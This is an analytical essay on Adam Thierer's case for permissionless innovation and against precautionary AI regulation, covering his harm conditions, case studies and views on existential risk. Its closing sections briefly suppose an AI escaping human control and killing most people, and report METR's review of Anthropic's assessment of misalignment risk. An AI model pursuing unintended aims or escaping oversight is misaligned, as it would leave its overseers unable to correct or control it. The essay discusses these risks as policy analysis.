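# Adam Thierer's case for permissionless innovation and against precautionary AI regulation

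## Who Adam Thierer is and what permissionless innovation means

Adam Thierer is an American technology-policy analyst who argues that people should be free to build and sell new technologies without first getting government permission. He calls this rule permissionless innovation. Since 2017 he has applied it to artificial intelligence, opposing pauses in AI development, licences for AI models, a federal AI agency and many of the AI laws proposed by US states.

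In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer recalls that he missed out on a parliamentary internship in 1991, took a job at the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, and worked on trade policy until a conversation about the internet led him to change fields. He went on to two Washington think tanks, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, where he directed telecommunications studies. According to Cato Unbound's *Adam Thierer*, he moved in 2005 to the Progress and Freedom Foundation, and he later became its president. He then spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, before moving in 2022 to R Street, another Washington think tank, according to its staff biography, *Adam Thierer*. He still worked there in November 2026, when he contributed to the R Street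 Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026).

For much of this time he also wrote for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog whose contributors describe its purpose as "keeping politicians' hands off the 'net". He developed his arguments there, and in law review articles and filings to federal agencies, before publishing *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014. In a revised and enlarged edition, Thierer (2016) added a section on the question readers of the first edition had asked him most often, which was when a government should regulate a technology in advance.

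The book hardly touches AI. Thierer's running list of his writings on the subject includes a 2017 Mercatus paper with Andrea O'Sullivan and Raymond Russell, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, and a chapter in *Evasive Entrepreneurs* (2020) on soft law, the standards, codes and guidance that shape conduct but are not legally binding. Several R Street studies followed in 2023, including one on existential risk. In a May 2024 essay, he proposed a moratorium, a fixed period in which states could not enforce AI-specific laws. He was still applying the rule in September 2026, when he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a congressional bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism*.

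### Two default rules

Thierer begins the book with what he calls the permission question: whether people who create a new technology must get officials' approval before they develop and release it. One answer is the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that governments should curtail or forbid an innovation until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm to individuals, groups, or cultural norms, laws and traditions. The other is permissionless innovation, which lets people experiment with new technologies and business models by default, unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. Society deals with any problems as they arise.

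Thierer says the phrase "permissionless innovation" has been popular in Silicon Valley since the mid-1990s and that its origin is uncertain. He credits Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, with the claim that the internet produced economic benefits because entrepreneurs could try things on it without a regulator's approval. Thierer wants to apply the same rule to physical things such as drones, driverless cars and medical devices.

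The dispute is over the default and the burden of proof. Often nobody can show whether a new product will do harm. Under precaution, the product then stays off the market. Under Thierer's rule, which he shortens to "innovation allowed", it goes on sale, and whoever wants to stop it has to produce the evidence. The two definitions also set different standards of proof, since the developer has to rule out any harm while the regulator has to show serious harm. A legislature could separate the standard from the burden by requiring a developer to show only that serious harm is unlikely. This would keep the burden on the developer but require far less than Thierer's definition of precaution does.

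Defenders of precaution often hold a weaker version like this one. Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* summarizes a white paper by Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University. They take the principle to mean considering possible future harms and acting on them before full certainty arrives, which does not oblige anyone to prove a product harmless. Rosner and Bakir want to drop "straw man caricatures" and the supposed choice between innovation and regulation. They cite the European Union's draft AI rules as an attempt by lawmakers to do both, since the rules would ban a few uses and rely on voluntary codes of conduct for lower-risk ones.

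Thierer knew of the weaker versions. In an endnote he quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who writes that the precautionary principle "takes many forms" and says they share the idea that regulators should guard against potential harms even when the causal chain is unclear. So the charge of caricature is partly fair, because an argument against demanding proof of harmlessness doesn't rule out demanding reasonable evidence.

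Thierer's position is also milder than the phrase "permissionless innovation" suggests. He writes that it "is not an absolutist position" and calls it an aspirational goal. He expects courts to keep hearing product liability and contract cases, and the Federal Trade Commission to keep policing unfair and deceptive practices. He accepts that "a dose of precautionary policy" may at times be necessary.

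### When precaution makes sense

In the section he added in 2016, Thierer tries to say when precaution is justified. He proposes replacing the precautionary principle with an "anti-catastrophe principle", a phrase he takes from Sunstein, which would limit precaution to the clearest worst cases. He sorts harms in five ways to identify those cases.

| | Precaution might make sense | Precaution generally doesn't make sense |
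|---|---|---|
| Probability | Highly probable | Highly improbable |
| Kind | Tangible (physical) | Intangible (psychic) |
| Timing | Immediate | Distant, or on an unclear timeline |
| Permanence | Irreversible | Reversible or changeable |
| Scale | Catastrophic | Mundane or trivial |

Thierer names only the two ends of each row. A product that kills a few hundred people a year is neither catastrophic in the ordinary sense nor trivial, and much safety regulation deals with harms of about that size.

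Thierer would decide individual cases by benefit-cost analysis, because the table alone can't settle them. He follows the procedure of the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews many federal rules. An agency first states the problem it means to solve, then sets out the alternatives, including state rules, voluntary action by industry, private lawsuits and no regulation at all. Finally, it estimates the benefits and costs, in numbers where it can and in words where it can't. Thierer stresses opportunity cost, the benefits that people forgo when a rule prevents an experiment, because nobody sees the products that were never made. He complains that the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission do not have to do any of this.

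Thierer's version of benefit-cost analysis is weighted against preemptive regulation. In an ordinary analysis, a rule is justified whenever its benefits exceed its costs. Thierer asks advocates of preemptive control to show that the benefits "clearly outweigh the costs of ongoing experimentation", and he wants agencies to exhaust every other option first. These requirements are consistent with allowing innovation by default, but they mean the analysis cannot serve as neutral support for that default.

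Thierer's argument concerns precaution that a government imposes by law. He has little quarrel with families, firms and other organisations that take precautions for themselves, and he thinks it may be far wiser for them to do so. If one hospital declines to use a new device, others can still try it, whereas a ban stops everyone. He also warns against turning every sound ethical rule into a legal one. The distinction between voluntary and legal precaution is weakest where the harm falls on outsiders, who have no say in how careful a company decides to be.

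### Uranium, a gene test and human cloning

Thierer's examples of justified control are uranium and bazookas. He mentions them in a single sentence without testing either against his five conditions, and neither seems to meet all of them. A nuclear explosion would be physical, irreversible and catastrophic, but any one buyer of uranium is very unlikely to build a bomb, and doing so would take years. A bazooka can kill people immediately, but it does far less damage than a nuclear weapon.

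Uranium could still meet the test of highly probable harm if one counts the risk across all buyers, since somebody would sooner or later misuse weapons-grade material if shops sold it freely. Counting this way is sensible, but it makes the test much looser, because almost any dangerous technology will look likely to do harm once one counts every possible user over a long enough time. Thierer also does not favor precaution for every use of uranium. In the R Street Institute interview, he gives nuclear power as his "ultimate example" of an industry that excessive precaution has ruined.

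Thierer returns several times to 23andMe as a contrasting case. The company sold a $99 kit that let customers send in a saliva sample and get reports on their genetic risk of disease. In November 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, ordered it to stop marketing the service. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Global Innovation Arbitrage* (2014), Thierer accused the agency of "actively thwarting innovation". He pointed out that the kit was by then on sale in Britain, where the regulator thought people could use it with caution. The title is his term for the movement of innovators and investment to countries with friendlier rules.

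The post leaves out most of the agency's reasons. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) concerned a service that offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions. Some reports covered the BRCA genes, which affect the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The agency wrote that a false positive could lead a patient to have preventive surgery, and a false negative could hide a real danger. A wrong result on sensitivity to warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, could cause a clot or a haemorrhage if the patient changed the dose. The agency had held more than 14 meetings and calls with the company since July 2009. More than five years after sales began, it still had no assurance that the tests worked for their advertised uses. It had not heard from the company since May, and the company had since started advertising on television.

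These harms meet some of the five conditions in Thierer's table. They are physical and could follow fairly soon after a wrong result, and surgery and death are irreversible. They would be terrible for the patient but not catastrophic for society, and nobody outside the company could say how probable they were, because the company had not supplied the studies. The kit should have stayed on sale if a harm must meet all five conditions, but the order was right if three are enough.

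The case is also a problem for Thierer's view of who should bear the burden of proof. He would require the regulator to make a compelling case, but the company was much better placed than anyone else to find out how often its own tests were wrong, and a company has little reason to look if its product can stay on sale until someone else proves harm. The FDA wanted evidence that the tests worked. That put the burden on the developer, as precaution does, but it was much less than the proof of harmlessness in Thierer's definition of precaution. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *The FDA and 23andMe* describes the agency as "on firm ground" as long as the service could give inaccurate results.

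In April 2017, the FDA authorised 23andMe to sell reports on genetic risk for ten conditions, including late-onset Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease (23andMe, 2017). AJMC's *FDA to Permit Marketing of Direct-to-Consumer Tests for Genetic Health Risks* (2017) described this as a reversal of policy, which the agency reached after reviewing the supporting data under a procedure for new devices of low to moderate risk. Thierer's supporters can say that Americans went without useful information for more than three years, while the FDA's supporters can say that the company completed the studies it was required to do.

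An older episode supports Thierer's case a little more. Stanford Law School's *Controlling Direct Access to Personal Health Information* compares the order to the FDA's ban on home AIDS tests in the 1980s, when the agency feared unreliable results and poor counselling, and campaigners feared suicides. The agency approved two home collection kits in 1996. More than 175,000 people bought one within a year, and the suicide rate did not rise with the wider testing. But both the tests and the treatments had improved by then, so the episode shows that the fear was mistaken in 1996 but is weaker evidence that the ban was mistaken when the agency imposed it.

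Thierer finds the case for "policy prudence" easier to make with human cloning and genetic experiments on humans, because these techniques bear on what it means to be human and on the relation between generations. He asks whether parents should be able to select their children's traits, or at least spare them particular diseases, and how much of a body people could replace with machinery before they stopped being human. He does not answer these questions or say whether prudence would mean a ban, a licence or only a longer debate.

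By the five conditions in Thierer's own table, these worries make a weak case for precaution. Many of them are intangible, and the effects lie a generation or more away. Only irreversibility clearly favours precaution, since people pass altered genes on to their descendants. The case for precaution here must therefore rest on something outside the five conditions, which seems to be the moral weight of the subject. Thierer recognises that this reasoning could be extended to other technologies, because a philosopher can argue that any technology changes what it means to be human. He replies that few technologies have much direct influence on the matter, but he offers no way to tell which ones do.

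### All five conditions, or some of them?

Thierer does not make clear how many conditions a harm has to meet to justify precaution. When he introduces the anti-catastrophe principle, he lists four and leaves out probability, which appears only in the table that follows. Three pages later, he uses "or" when he says policymakers should be concerned about "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic outcomes". In the R Street Institute interview, he joins all five conditions with "and", but claims only that such a harm gives "higher grounds" for some form of precaution. A harm that meets all five therefore makes a strong case, but he leaves open what a regulator should do about one that meets three or four.

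Thierer's five conditions for precaution are most workable when read as a scale, where a harm that meets more of them justifies firmer precaution and benefit-cost analysis decides the particular case. If a harm had to meet all five, his own examples would not qualify, and if one were enough, nearly everything would, since many ordinary products can do immediate physical harm. Reading the conditions as a scale also fits his hedges ("might", "generally", "at least a light version"). But he doesn't weight the conditions, so two people could both accept the test and still disagree about 23andMe.

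Thierer's two tools, benefit-cost analysis and the table, would differ most on a harm that is catastrophic but improbable. Suppose a technology has one chance in a thousand of causing damage worth 10 trillion dollars. The expected loss is 0.001 × 10 trillion, or 10 billion dollars, so a rule that removed the risk at a cost of one billion dollars would easily pass a benefit-cost analysis. In the table, the same harm falls under "highly improbable", where precaution generally makes no sense. Thierer does not say which tool should win when they conflict. He does quote Sunstein's warning that steps against one catastrophe can create the risk of another, which is a reason to count all of a rule's drawbacks but not a reason to ignore small probabilities.

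The arithmetic also works only if somebody knows the probability. In an endnote to the sentence stating his exception, Thierer quotes the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who gives the precautionary principle a "legitimate but limited role". Majone would allow it where irreversible damage is imminent, and also where scientists understand the causes too poorly to agree. The second case is hard to reconcile with Thierer's first condition, that the harm be highly probable. Nobody can show that when the causes are obscure, as with the catastrophes that some researchers fear from AI. Thierer's burden of proof would therefore let development go ahead in a case where Majone would allow precaution.

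## Why Thierer would let experiments run first

A rule that makes regulators prove harm will sometimes let a harmful product onto the market. Thierer accepts this because he believes that societies learn mainly by trial and error, that people lose a great deal when inventions are blocked, that most fears of new technology turn out to be exaggerated, and that courts and other institutions can deal with the real harms afterwards. These beliefs depend on one another. If harms were hard to repair, for example, learning from mistakes would do much more damage.

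### Learning from mistakes

Thierer takes his argument about learning from Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist who published *Searching for Safety* in 1988. Wildavsky compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harms, with resilience, which means keeping the capacity to recover and learn from them. As Thierer retells it, Wildavsky objected to "trial without error", the demand that people know how an experiment will end before they begin it. Nobody can meet that demand, so a strict version would forbid all experiments. A milder version still makes new things more expensive to try, so people keep their existing practices and the hazards that come with them. For example, a regulator who delays an unfamiliar but safer machine leaves the more dangerous old one in use.

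Wildavsky also said that regulators often guess wrong about which things are dangerous and make up for it with blanket prohibitions, which forbid some actions that would have made people safer. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) quotes him on this point.

Thierer ranks four responses to risk from most to least restrictive. The first is prohibition, and the second is anticipatory regulation such as licensing. The third is resilience, by which he means education, labelling and industry self-regulation. The fourth is adaptation, in which people learn to live with a risk through experience and social norms. He wants governments to start with resilience and adaptation.

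But people learn from an error only if they notice it, trace it to its cause and can still change course. With asbestos, this took decades, because the diseases it causes often appear twenty years or more after exposure. Thierer's exception for catastrophes covers some harms that leave no chance to try again. It offers little protection against slow, hidden harms, because under his five-condition test, a harm being distant is a reason against precaution.

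Experiments can also take place under a system of permission. A drug company needs the FDA's consent for a clinical trial, which gives the drug to a limited number of volunteers, compares them with a control group and stops if the drug proves dangerous. A mass release reaches far more people, and people may learn less from it because nobody has arranged a comparison. Thierer answers that the need for permission keeps people from trying at all. He quotes a venture capitalist, Tim Chang, who says he runs away from any business plan that needs FDA approval. This is evidence that requiring permission discourages investment, but it doesn't show that unregulated sales would produce the same knowledge as trials.

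### What delay costs

Driverless cars are Thierer's best example of this harm, because he can measure it in deaths. When he wrote, more than 30,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and driver error was the main cause of over 90 percent of crashes. Thierer and colleagues report projections that he and Caleb Watney sent to the federal road safety agency in 2016.

| Slowdown in deployment | Additional deaths | Period | Average per year |
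|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,500 | 31 years | 500 |
| 10% | 34,600 | 33 years | about 1,050 |
| 25% | 112,400 | 40 years | 2,810 |

The periods are roughly how long a thirty-year changeover would take at 95, 90 or 75 percent of its normal speed (30 ÷ 0.75 = 40, for instance). The projections are based on the assumption that driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, and they include the deaths that delay causes without subtracting any that a safety review might prevent.

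The first assumption matters most. Suppose the figure of 500 for the smallest delay is based on the cars eventually preventing 90 percent of 30,000 annual deaths. About 3,000 deaths a year would remain, and the review that caused the delay would have to prevent one in six of them to make up for it. If the cars would prevent only half the deaths, the same delay would cause about 280 deaths a year and 15,000 deaths would remain, so the review would need to prevent fewer than one in fifty. Thierer's case is therefore strong if the cars are already very safe, which is what a review would try to find out. A bad crash can also cause delay, as when Uber suspended its road tests for months after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

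### The American internet and the European one

Thierer's largest example is the internet. Until the early 1990s, the American government barred commerce on it and its predecessor, ARPAnet. A 1982 handbook from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit was "both anti-social and illegal". Thierer argues that the ban looked harmless because nobody could yet see what it was preventing.

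The Clinton administration then opened the network to business. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress declined to regulate the internet like older media, and Section 230 of the act shielded online platforms from liability for what their users post. In a 1997 framework, the White House said the private sector should lead. Thierer thinks today's internet would probably not exist without Section 230.

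In 1995 the European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive, which restricted how companies could collect and use personal data. Thierer and colleagues argue that the directive held back targeted advertising, the business on which Google and Facebook grew, and made investors less willing to fund European start-ups. By 2015, according to Thierer, 11 of the world's 15 most valuable internet companies were American and none was European.

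Europe and the United States differ in much more than their data laws. Thierer and colleagues report a growing consensus that the gap is "fundamentally cultural", because Americans tolerate business failure and Europeans treat it as a personal tragedy. If culture explains much of the gap, regulation explains less of it. They also count Chinese firms among the twenty leading internet companies of 2015, even though China's government censors and licenses online services.

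The legal scholar Anu Bradford develops this objection in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She attributes Europe's lag to a market still divided among national laws and languages, weaker capital markets, harsher bankruptcy rules and less success in attracting skilled immigrants. A European founder who faced no data rules would still have trouble raising money and selling across borders. Some rules may still have held Europe back, but the size of its lag doesn't show by how much. In *Between Permission and Protection* (2025), Larouche and Yu find no sound theory of how law affects innovation in the legal literature, which is a reason to distrust confident claims on either side.

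In 2017 Thierer and his co-authors warned that Europe's data rules could eventually burden AI. The EU went further and adopted its AI Act in 2024. According to Emotional AI, the draft proposed to ban only a few uses, including harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scores that lead to unfair treatment in other contexts. For many other systems, the draft relied on transparency and voluntary codes, which Thierer himself recommends. The Act comes closest to the precaution he opposes in its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, where developers must meet requirements before they sell a system.

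Thierer expects strict rules to bring more of the global innovation arbitrage he saw with 23andMe. Amazon told the American aviation regulator that it would move more of its drone research abroad unless it could soon test outdoors, and Britain opened its roads to driverless cars to attract their makers. These cases suggest that rules affect where companies experiment, but they are weaker evidence that the rules were wrong, since Amazon stood to gain from making the threat. A company that moves its laboratory must still obey the law wherever it sells the product.

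### False alarms

Thierer calls an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology a technopanic, the subject of his 2013 law review article *Technopanics*. He also complains of threat inflation, which means raising more alarm than a disinterested analysis would justify. One of his examples is talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor", which compares attacks on computer networks to a raid that killed thousands of people.

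Thierer gives several explanations for these reactions. People judge risks by the events they remember most easily, so they worry more about sharks than ladders. Parents forget that their own elders complained about the gadgets they grew up with, and critics remember the past as better than it was. Alarming stories sell newspapers and attract research money, while established companies use fear to keep out rivals. Many people also believe a new medium will harm others more than themselves, and they ask the government to protect other people from it.

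All of this would also happen if a danger were real, so it can explain why false alarms are common without showing that any particular alarm is false. Companies selling a technology also have reasons to play down its risks.

As evidence, Thierer cites fears about new technologies that later faded. The *New York Times* complained in 1858 that the telegraph was "too fast for the truth". Privacy campaigners attacked Gmail in 2004 because Google matched advertisements to the words in people's messages, yet by 2012 it had 425 million users. In his account, people resist a technology, then adapt to it and finally take it for granted.

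But in two of his cases, the alarm led to useful law. He describes how cameras provoked Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis to write "The Right to Privacy" in 1890. American courts later drew on it to create the privacy torts, or grounds for suing, that Thierer himself relies on. He also recalls a 1966 *Life* magazine cover story about cheap bugging devices, and says that the expected wave of bugging never came. That may be partly because Congress made it a crime in 1968 to bug other people's conversations or to sell devices designed mainly for doing so. His list also leaves out warnings that proved right, such as doctors' objections to leaded petrol in the 1920s, about fifty years before the United States began to phase it out.

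Thierer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI and say that much of the public's understanding of it comes from dystopian films and books. But they concede that some experts have made doomsday predictions "more tethered in reality", citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and their point about fiction does not rebut those predictions.

### The test of jobs

Fear of mass unemployment is a good test, because people have voiced it for two centuries and we can check what happened. In *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn't*, published by the R Street Institute in July 2026, Thierer revisits forecasts from 2016. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said then that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Radiologists in the United States now earn over $500,000 a year on average. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI, bet that year that robots would take half of all warehouse jobs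 within ten years, leaving about 450,000. The warehouse industry now employs about 1.8 million people.

Thierer offers two explanations. One is Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with tasks that people find easy. The other is the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people then buy so much more of it that total use rises. If AI halves the hours of work needed for each medical scan, radiologists keep the same total hours only if patients have twice as many scans.

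Demand doesn't always grow that much. As Thierer and colleagues note, most Americans once worked on farms and fewer than 3 percent do now. The displaced workers found jobs in other industries. So the optimistic forecast for the whole economy depends on whether new kinds of work appear that people can still do better or more cheaply than machines.

Recent figures mostly favour Thierer. His R Street Institute article cites a Vanguard report that jobs and real wages have grown faster in the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the labour market. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don't Bet on It Now* (2026) reports the journalist Greg Ip's finding that employment in software, a supposedly vulnerable field, was at a record high in February. Thierer also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago finding that exposure to AI did not automatically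 lead to job losses between 2019 and 2024. The bank limited that conclusion to the short run, and its data end before AI agents came into wide use.

Thierer is too quick to declare another forecast wrong. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Thierer's own 2017 paper describes this as an estimate of what could happen "in coming decades". Many of the occupations they thought most at risk have added jobs, which counts against their forecast, but the period they had in mind isn't over.

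How much these false alarms tell us about AI depends on why they were false. A footnote in the paper by Thierer and colleagues quotes three economic historians, who write that early nineteenth-century machines "could only replace a limited number of human activities". Workers could move to the activities that remained, but that is less reassuring as AI becomes able to do more of them. Thierer and colleagues also predicted that most AI would stay "weak and highly specialized" for the next few decades, but within about six years a single chatbot could write software, translate and answer medical questions. The historical record is a reason to start out sceptical of a new alarm, though it is a poorer guide when the new technology lacks the limits that made the old alarms false.

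Speed is another difference. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, observes that three in five jobs held in 2018 were in professions unknown in 1940, but thinks AI may greatly speed up this change. New professions are little help to workers who lose their jobs before those professions appear.

Thierer's remedies have narrowed since 2017. That year, he and his co-authors discussed retraining, wage subsidies and a basic income, and argued that compensating people who lose out made progress easier to defend. In the 2026 article, he ridicules the "Big Plan" that every pundit seems to have and asks policymakers to remove barriers to new work. Tawil argues that the case for acting now does not depend on knowing which forecast is right. This holds at least for wage subsidies, which cost little extra if few workers end up in worse-paid jobs.

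### Repairing harm afterwards

Thierer's case for waiting also rests on the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. Thierer argues in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022) that Congress cannot keep up and passes most of the work to agencies that are also overwhelmed. In his 2016 book, he proposes that every new technology law expire after 18 months to two years unless legislators renew it.

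The book uses Free World Dialup, an early internet telephone service, to illustrate the problem. Its lawyers asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that telephone regulations did not apply to it. The commission agreed after 18 months, but by then Skype, whose foreign founders had not waited for American approval, had a two-year head start. In *Evasive Entrepreneurs* (2020), Thierer defends innovators who go ahead despite the rules. He had already praised volunteers who use 3-D printers to make artificial hands for children without asking the FDA.

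Courts are also slow, and they usually act only after someone is harmed. Thierer replies that judges can apply old principles, such as negligence and the duty to warn, to new products without waiting for a statute, and that companies that fear lawsuits will take care in advance. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Problems with Precautionary Principle-Minded Tech Regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), he preferred this body of law to any new regime or agency for a particular technology.

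Lawsuits work best when victims know what hurt them, but a person rejected by a hiring algorithm may never learn why. Thierer and his colleagues oppose government audits of algorithms partly because the code of a machine-learning program may reveal little, but a plaintiff's lawyer would face the same obstacle. They point to technical tools that can show whether a system followed a fair procedure without exposing its code. They also accept that AI used in policing and criminal sentencing may need more oversight.

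Section 230 is harder to fit into this scheme. The paper's ten-point checklist includes relying on the common law, but also includes a recommendation to "retain and expand" the immunity of online intermediaries. Where that immunity applies, a victim cannot sue the platform that could have removed a harmful post, only the user who posted it, who may be anonymous or penniless. Thierer fears that platforms facing liability would restrict speech and trade. That is a serious reason for immunity, but it means he cannot also rely on lawsuits to discipline the platforms.

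Thierer would leave other cases to existing consumer and civil-rights law, within limits. He and his colleagues worry that the Federal Trade Commission's interest in data practices that "could violate existing laws" will frighten developers, and they want to confine its authority to clear violations. They also reject legal scholar Danielle Citron's proposal to let the commission inspect companies' algorithms. Without that power, the commission would struggle to find many of the clear violations they want it to pursue.

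Thierer relies on soft law for much of the rest, such as the safety standard for personal care robots that the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2014. Committees of experts can revise such a standard without waiting for a legislature. Regulatory sandboxes offer similar flexibility. An agency relaxes some rules for a supervised trial and can collect evidence before it writes permanent ones.

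The obvious weakness of soft law is that companies can ignore it. Thierer's partial answer is that the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that publicly promises to follow a standard and then breaks that promise. But a careless company can avoid this by promising nothing, so soft law is most binding on companies that were already willing to cooperate.

### Caricature and corporate interests

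According to Emotional AI's summary of *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy* (2021), Rosner and Bakir think some policymakers in this camp present precaution as little better than Luddism to advance a neoliberal and libertarian agenda. They urge officials to use the language of precaution openly and to admit that innovation does not always have good results.

One table in Thierer's book lists "fear of risk and uncertainty" under precaution and "embrace of risk and uncertainty" under his own view, permissionless innovation. This leaves no place for someone who welcomes most inventions but wants safety tests for a few. He is more careful in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), where he acknowledges many hybrid approaches and says that what matters is whether the legal default is closer to precaution or to permissionless innovation.

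Critics also charge that his argument serves large companies. Thierer anticipates this in his preface, where he denies that his aim is "protecting corporate profits" or helping any particular industry. He says he is defending consumers' access to new products and everyone's freedom to experiment. He can point out that innovation often ruins established firms. News Corp. bought the social network MySpace for $580 million in 2005 and sold it for $35 million six years later. Incumbents also lobby for rules that keep newcomers out, as taxi companies did against Uber.

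This is a better response to the charge about his motives than to the one about who benefits. Light regulation helps newcomers enter a market, but the same rules and immunities also protect the few that later dominate it.

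## Catastrophic risk, pauses and licences for AI models

An existential risk is a risk to the continued existence of humanity, and some researchers think that AI much more capable than people could pose one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error", because people can learn from an error only if some of them survive it. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, quotes Bostrom's sentence and calls Bostrom's work the most important on the subject.

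Thierer doesn't deny that an experiment could end in catastrophe, but he argues that this possibility doesn't automatically make precaution the right default. He spends most of the study on whether anyone could enforce precaution and on the downsides of trying.

### Thierer's answer to Bostrom

Thierer wants to reserve the word "existential" for threats to human survival. Some critics have applied it to social media. He considers this threat inflation and thinks it will make people ignore real dangers. His complaint about those critics is fair, but it does not apply to Bostrom, who was writing about human extinction.

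He also argues that governments would not obey a global ban. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and immediately began a huge secret programme to make them. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against land mines. Thierer expects no major power to give up AI capabilities that its rivals may be building in secret.

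The record is more mixed than this. About 160 countries joined the land mine treaty, and Thierer himself reports that the number of nuclear weapons worldwide fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000. He gives international efforts some of the credit but says nobody can tell how much, because nuclear weapons are also very expensive to make. Even an imperfect agreement can delay a dangerous technology. Bostrom wants to use that delay for what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

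Bostrom's most drastic proposal is a surveillance system that would let authorities stop destructive acts before they happen. Thierer asks who would pay for it, and why any government would give outsiders a live view of its laboratories. Officials would have to watch both useful and dangerous research, because the underlying science is much the same, and he thinks this would discourage work that reduces risk. A worldwide system of control could also become a tyranny.

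Thierer argues that stopping AI has other dangers. Society would lose tools that might protect it from other threats, and a country that stopped alone could be defenceless against one that had not. Enforcement could also lead to war. He discusses Stuxnet, the computer virus that the United States and Israel probably used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, and fears that governments will attack each other's AI programmes in the same way. But he overstates one opponent's position when he writes that a "prominent AI ethicist" suggested air strikes on data centres, "potentially even with nuclear weapons". Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war, but he had not proposed nuclear strikes.

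Instead of a global regulator, Thierer recommends constant communication between governments and developers, agreements among small groups of countries, and soft law. He recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell called in 1951 for a single world government to prevent nuclear catastrophe. No such government appeared, and the catastrophe did not happen. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk was small, because nobody would have survived one to record it. Governments also kept tight control of weapons-grade uranium during the Cold War, so humanity did not get through it by permissionless innovation.

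### The exception for autonomous weapons

Thierer concedes that everyone would agree that lethal autonomous weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets, pose risks that are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and that avoiding them may require some precautionary regulation. Those are three of his five conditions for precaution. He does not mention the other two, high probability and immediacy, here. Both appear in the study's closing list of harms that best justify precaution, where he joins the items with "or".

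This partly settles the question his book left open, because three conditions are enough here to justify some precaution. It also makes his position on advanced AI harder to defend, because an AI system that escaped human control and killed most of humanity would do harm just as tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. Thierer separates the two cases by saying that drones are physical objects that authorities can track, while governing superintelligent AI is a "far more open-ended and ambitious challenge". That is a reason to expect trouble enforcing a rule, but it does not reduce the danger.

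### Whether governments can control computing power

Developers train the most capable models on huge numbers of specialised chips, so a government might limit training by controlling the chips. Thierer doubts this would work. He argues that code is intangible and that people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers. He also quotes a Brookings scholar who says that uranium is hard to obtain, while data and computing power are "readily accessible".

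Evidence from 2026 counts against Thierer on the largest models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Nobody could build a site the size of Colossus 2 in secret. A comparison of two sites cannot show how much computing power exists elsewhere, but it suggests that inspectors could find the sites where companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Thierer also accepts narrow export controls on AI hardware, which make sense only if governments can control some of that hardware.

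Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, support Thierer's side of the argument. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts them only months behind the best closed models. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so controls on large computing sites could delay the first model with a dangerous ability but would do little once someone published a similar one. To stop people from running copies, a government would need something much closer to the surveillance that Thierer fears.

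### Whether the danger is distant and improbable

By Thierer's test, precaution generally makes no sense for distant or highly improbable harms. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, claimed that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

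Thierer can cite METR's best guess as evidence that catastrophe is not highly probable at present. METR's reason helps him less, because the models' limited ability will protect people less as models improve. The review also shows how hard it is for regulators to meet the burden of proof he sets. If specialists with access to unpublished evidence cannot measure the risk with confidence, a regulator can hardly prove that it is high.

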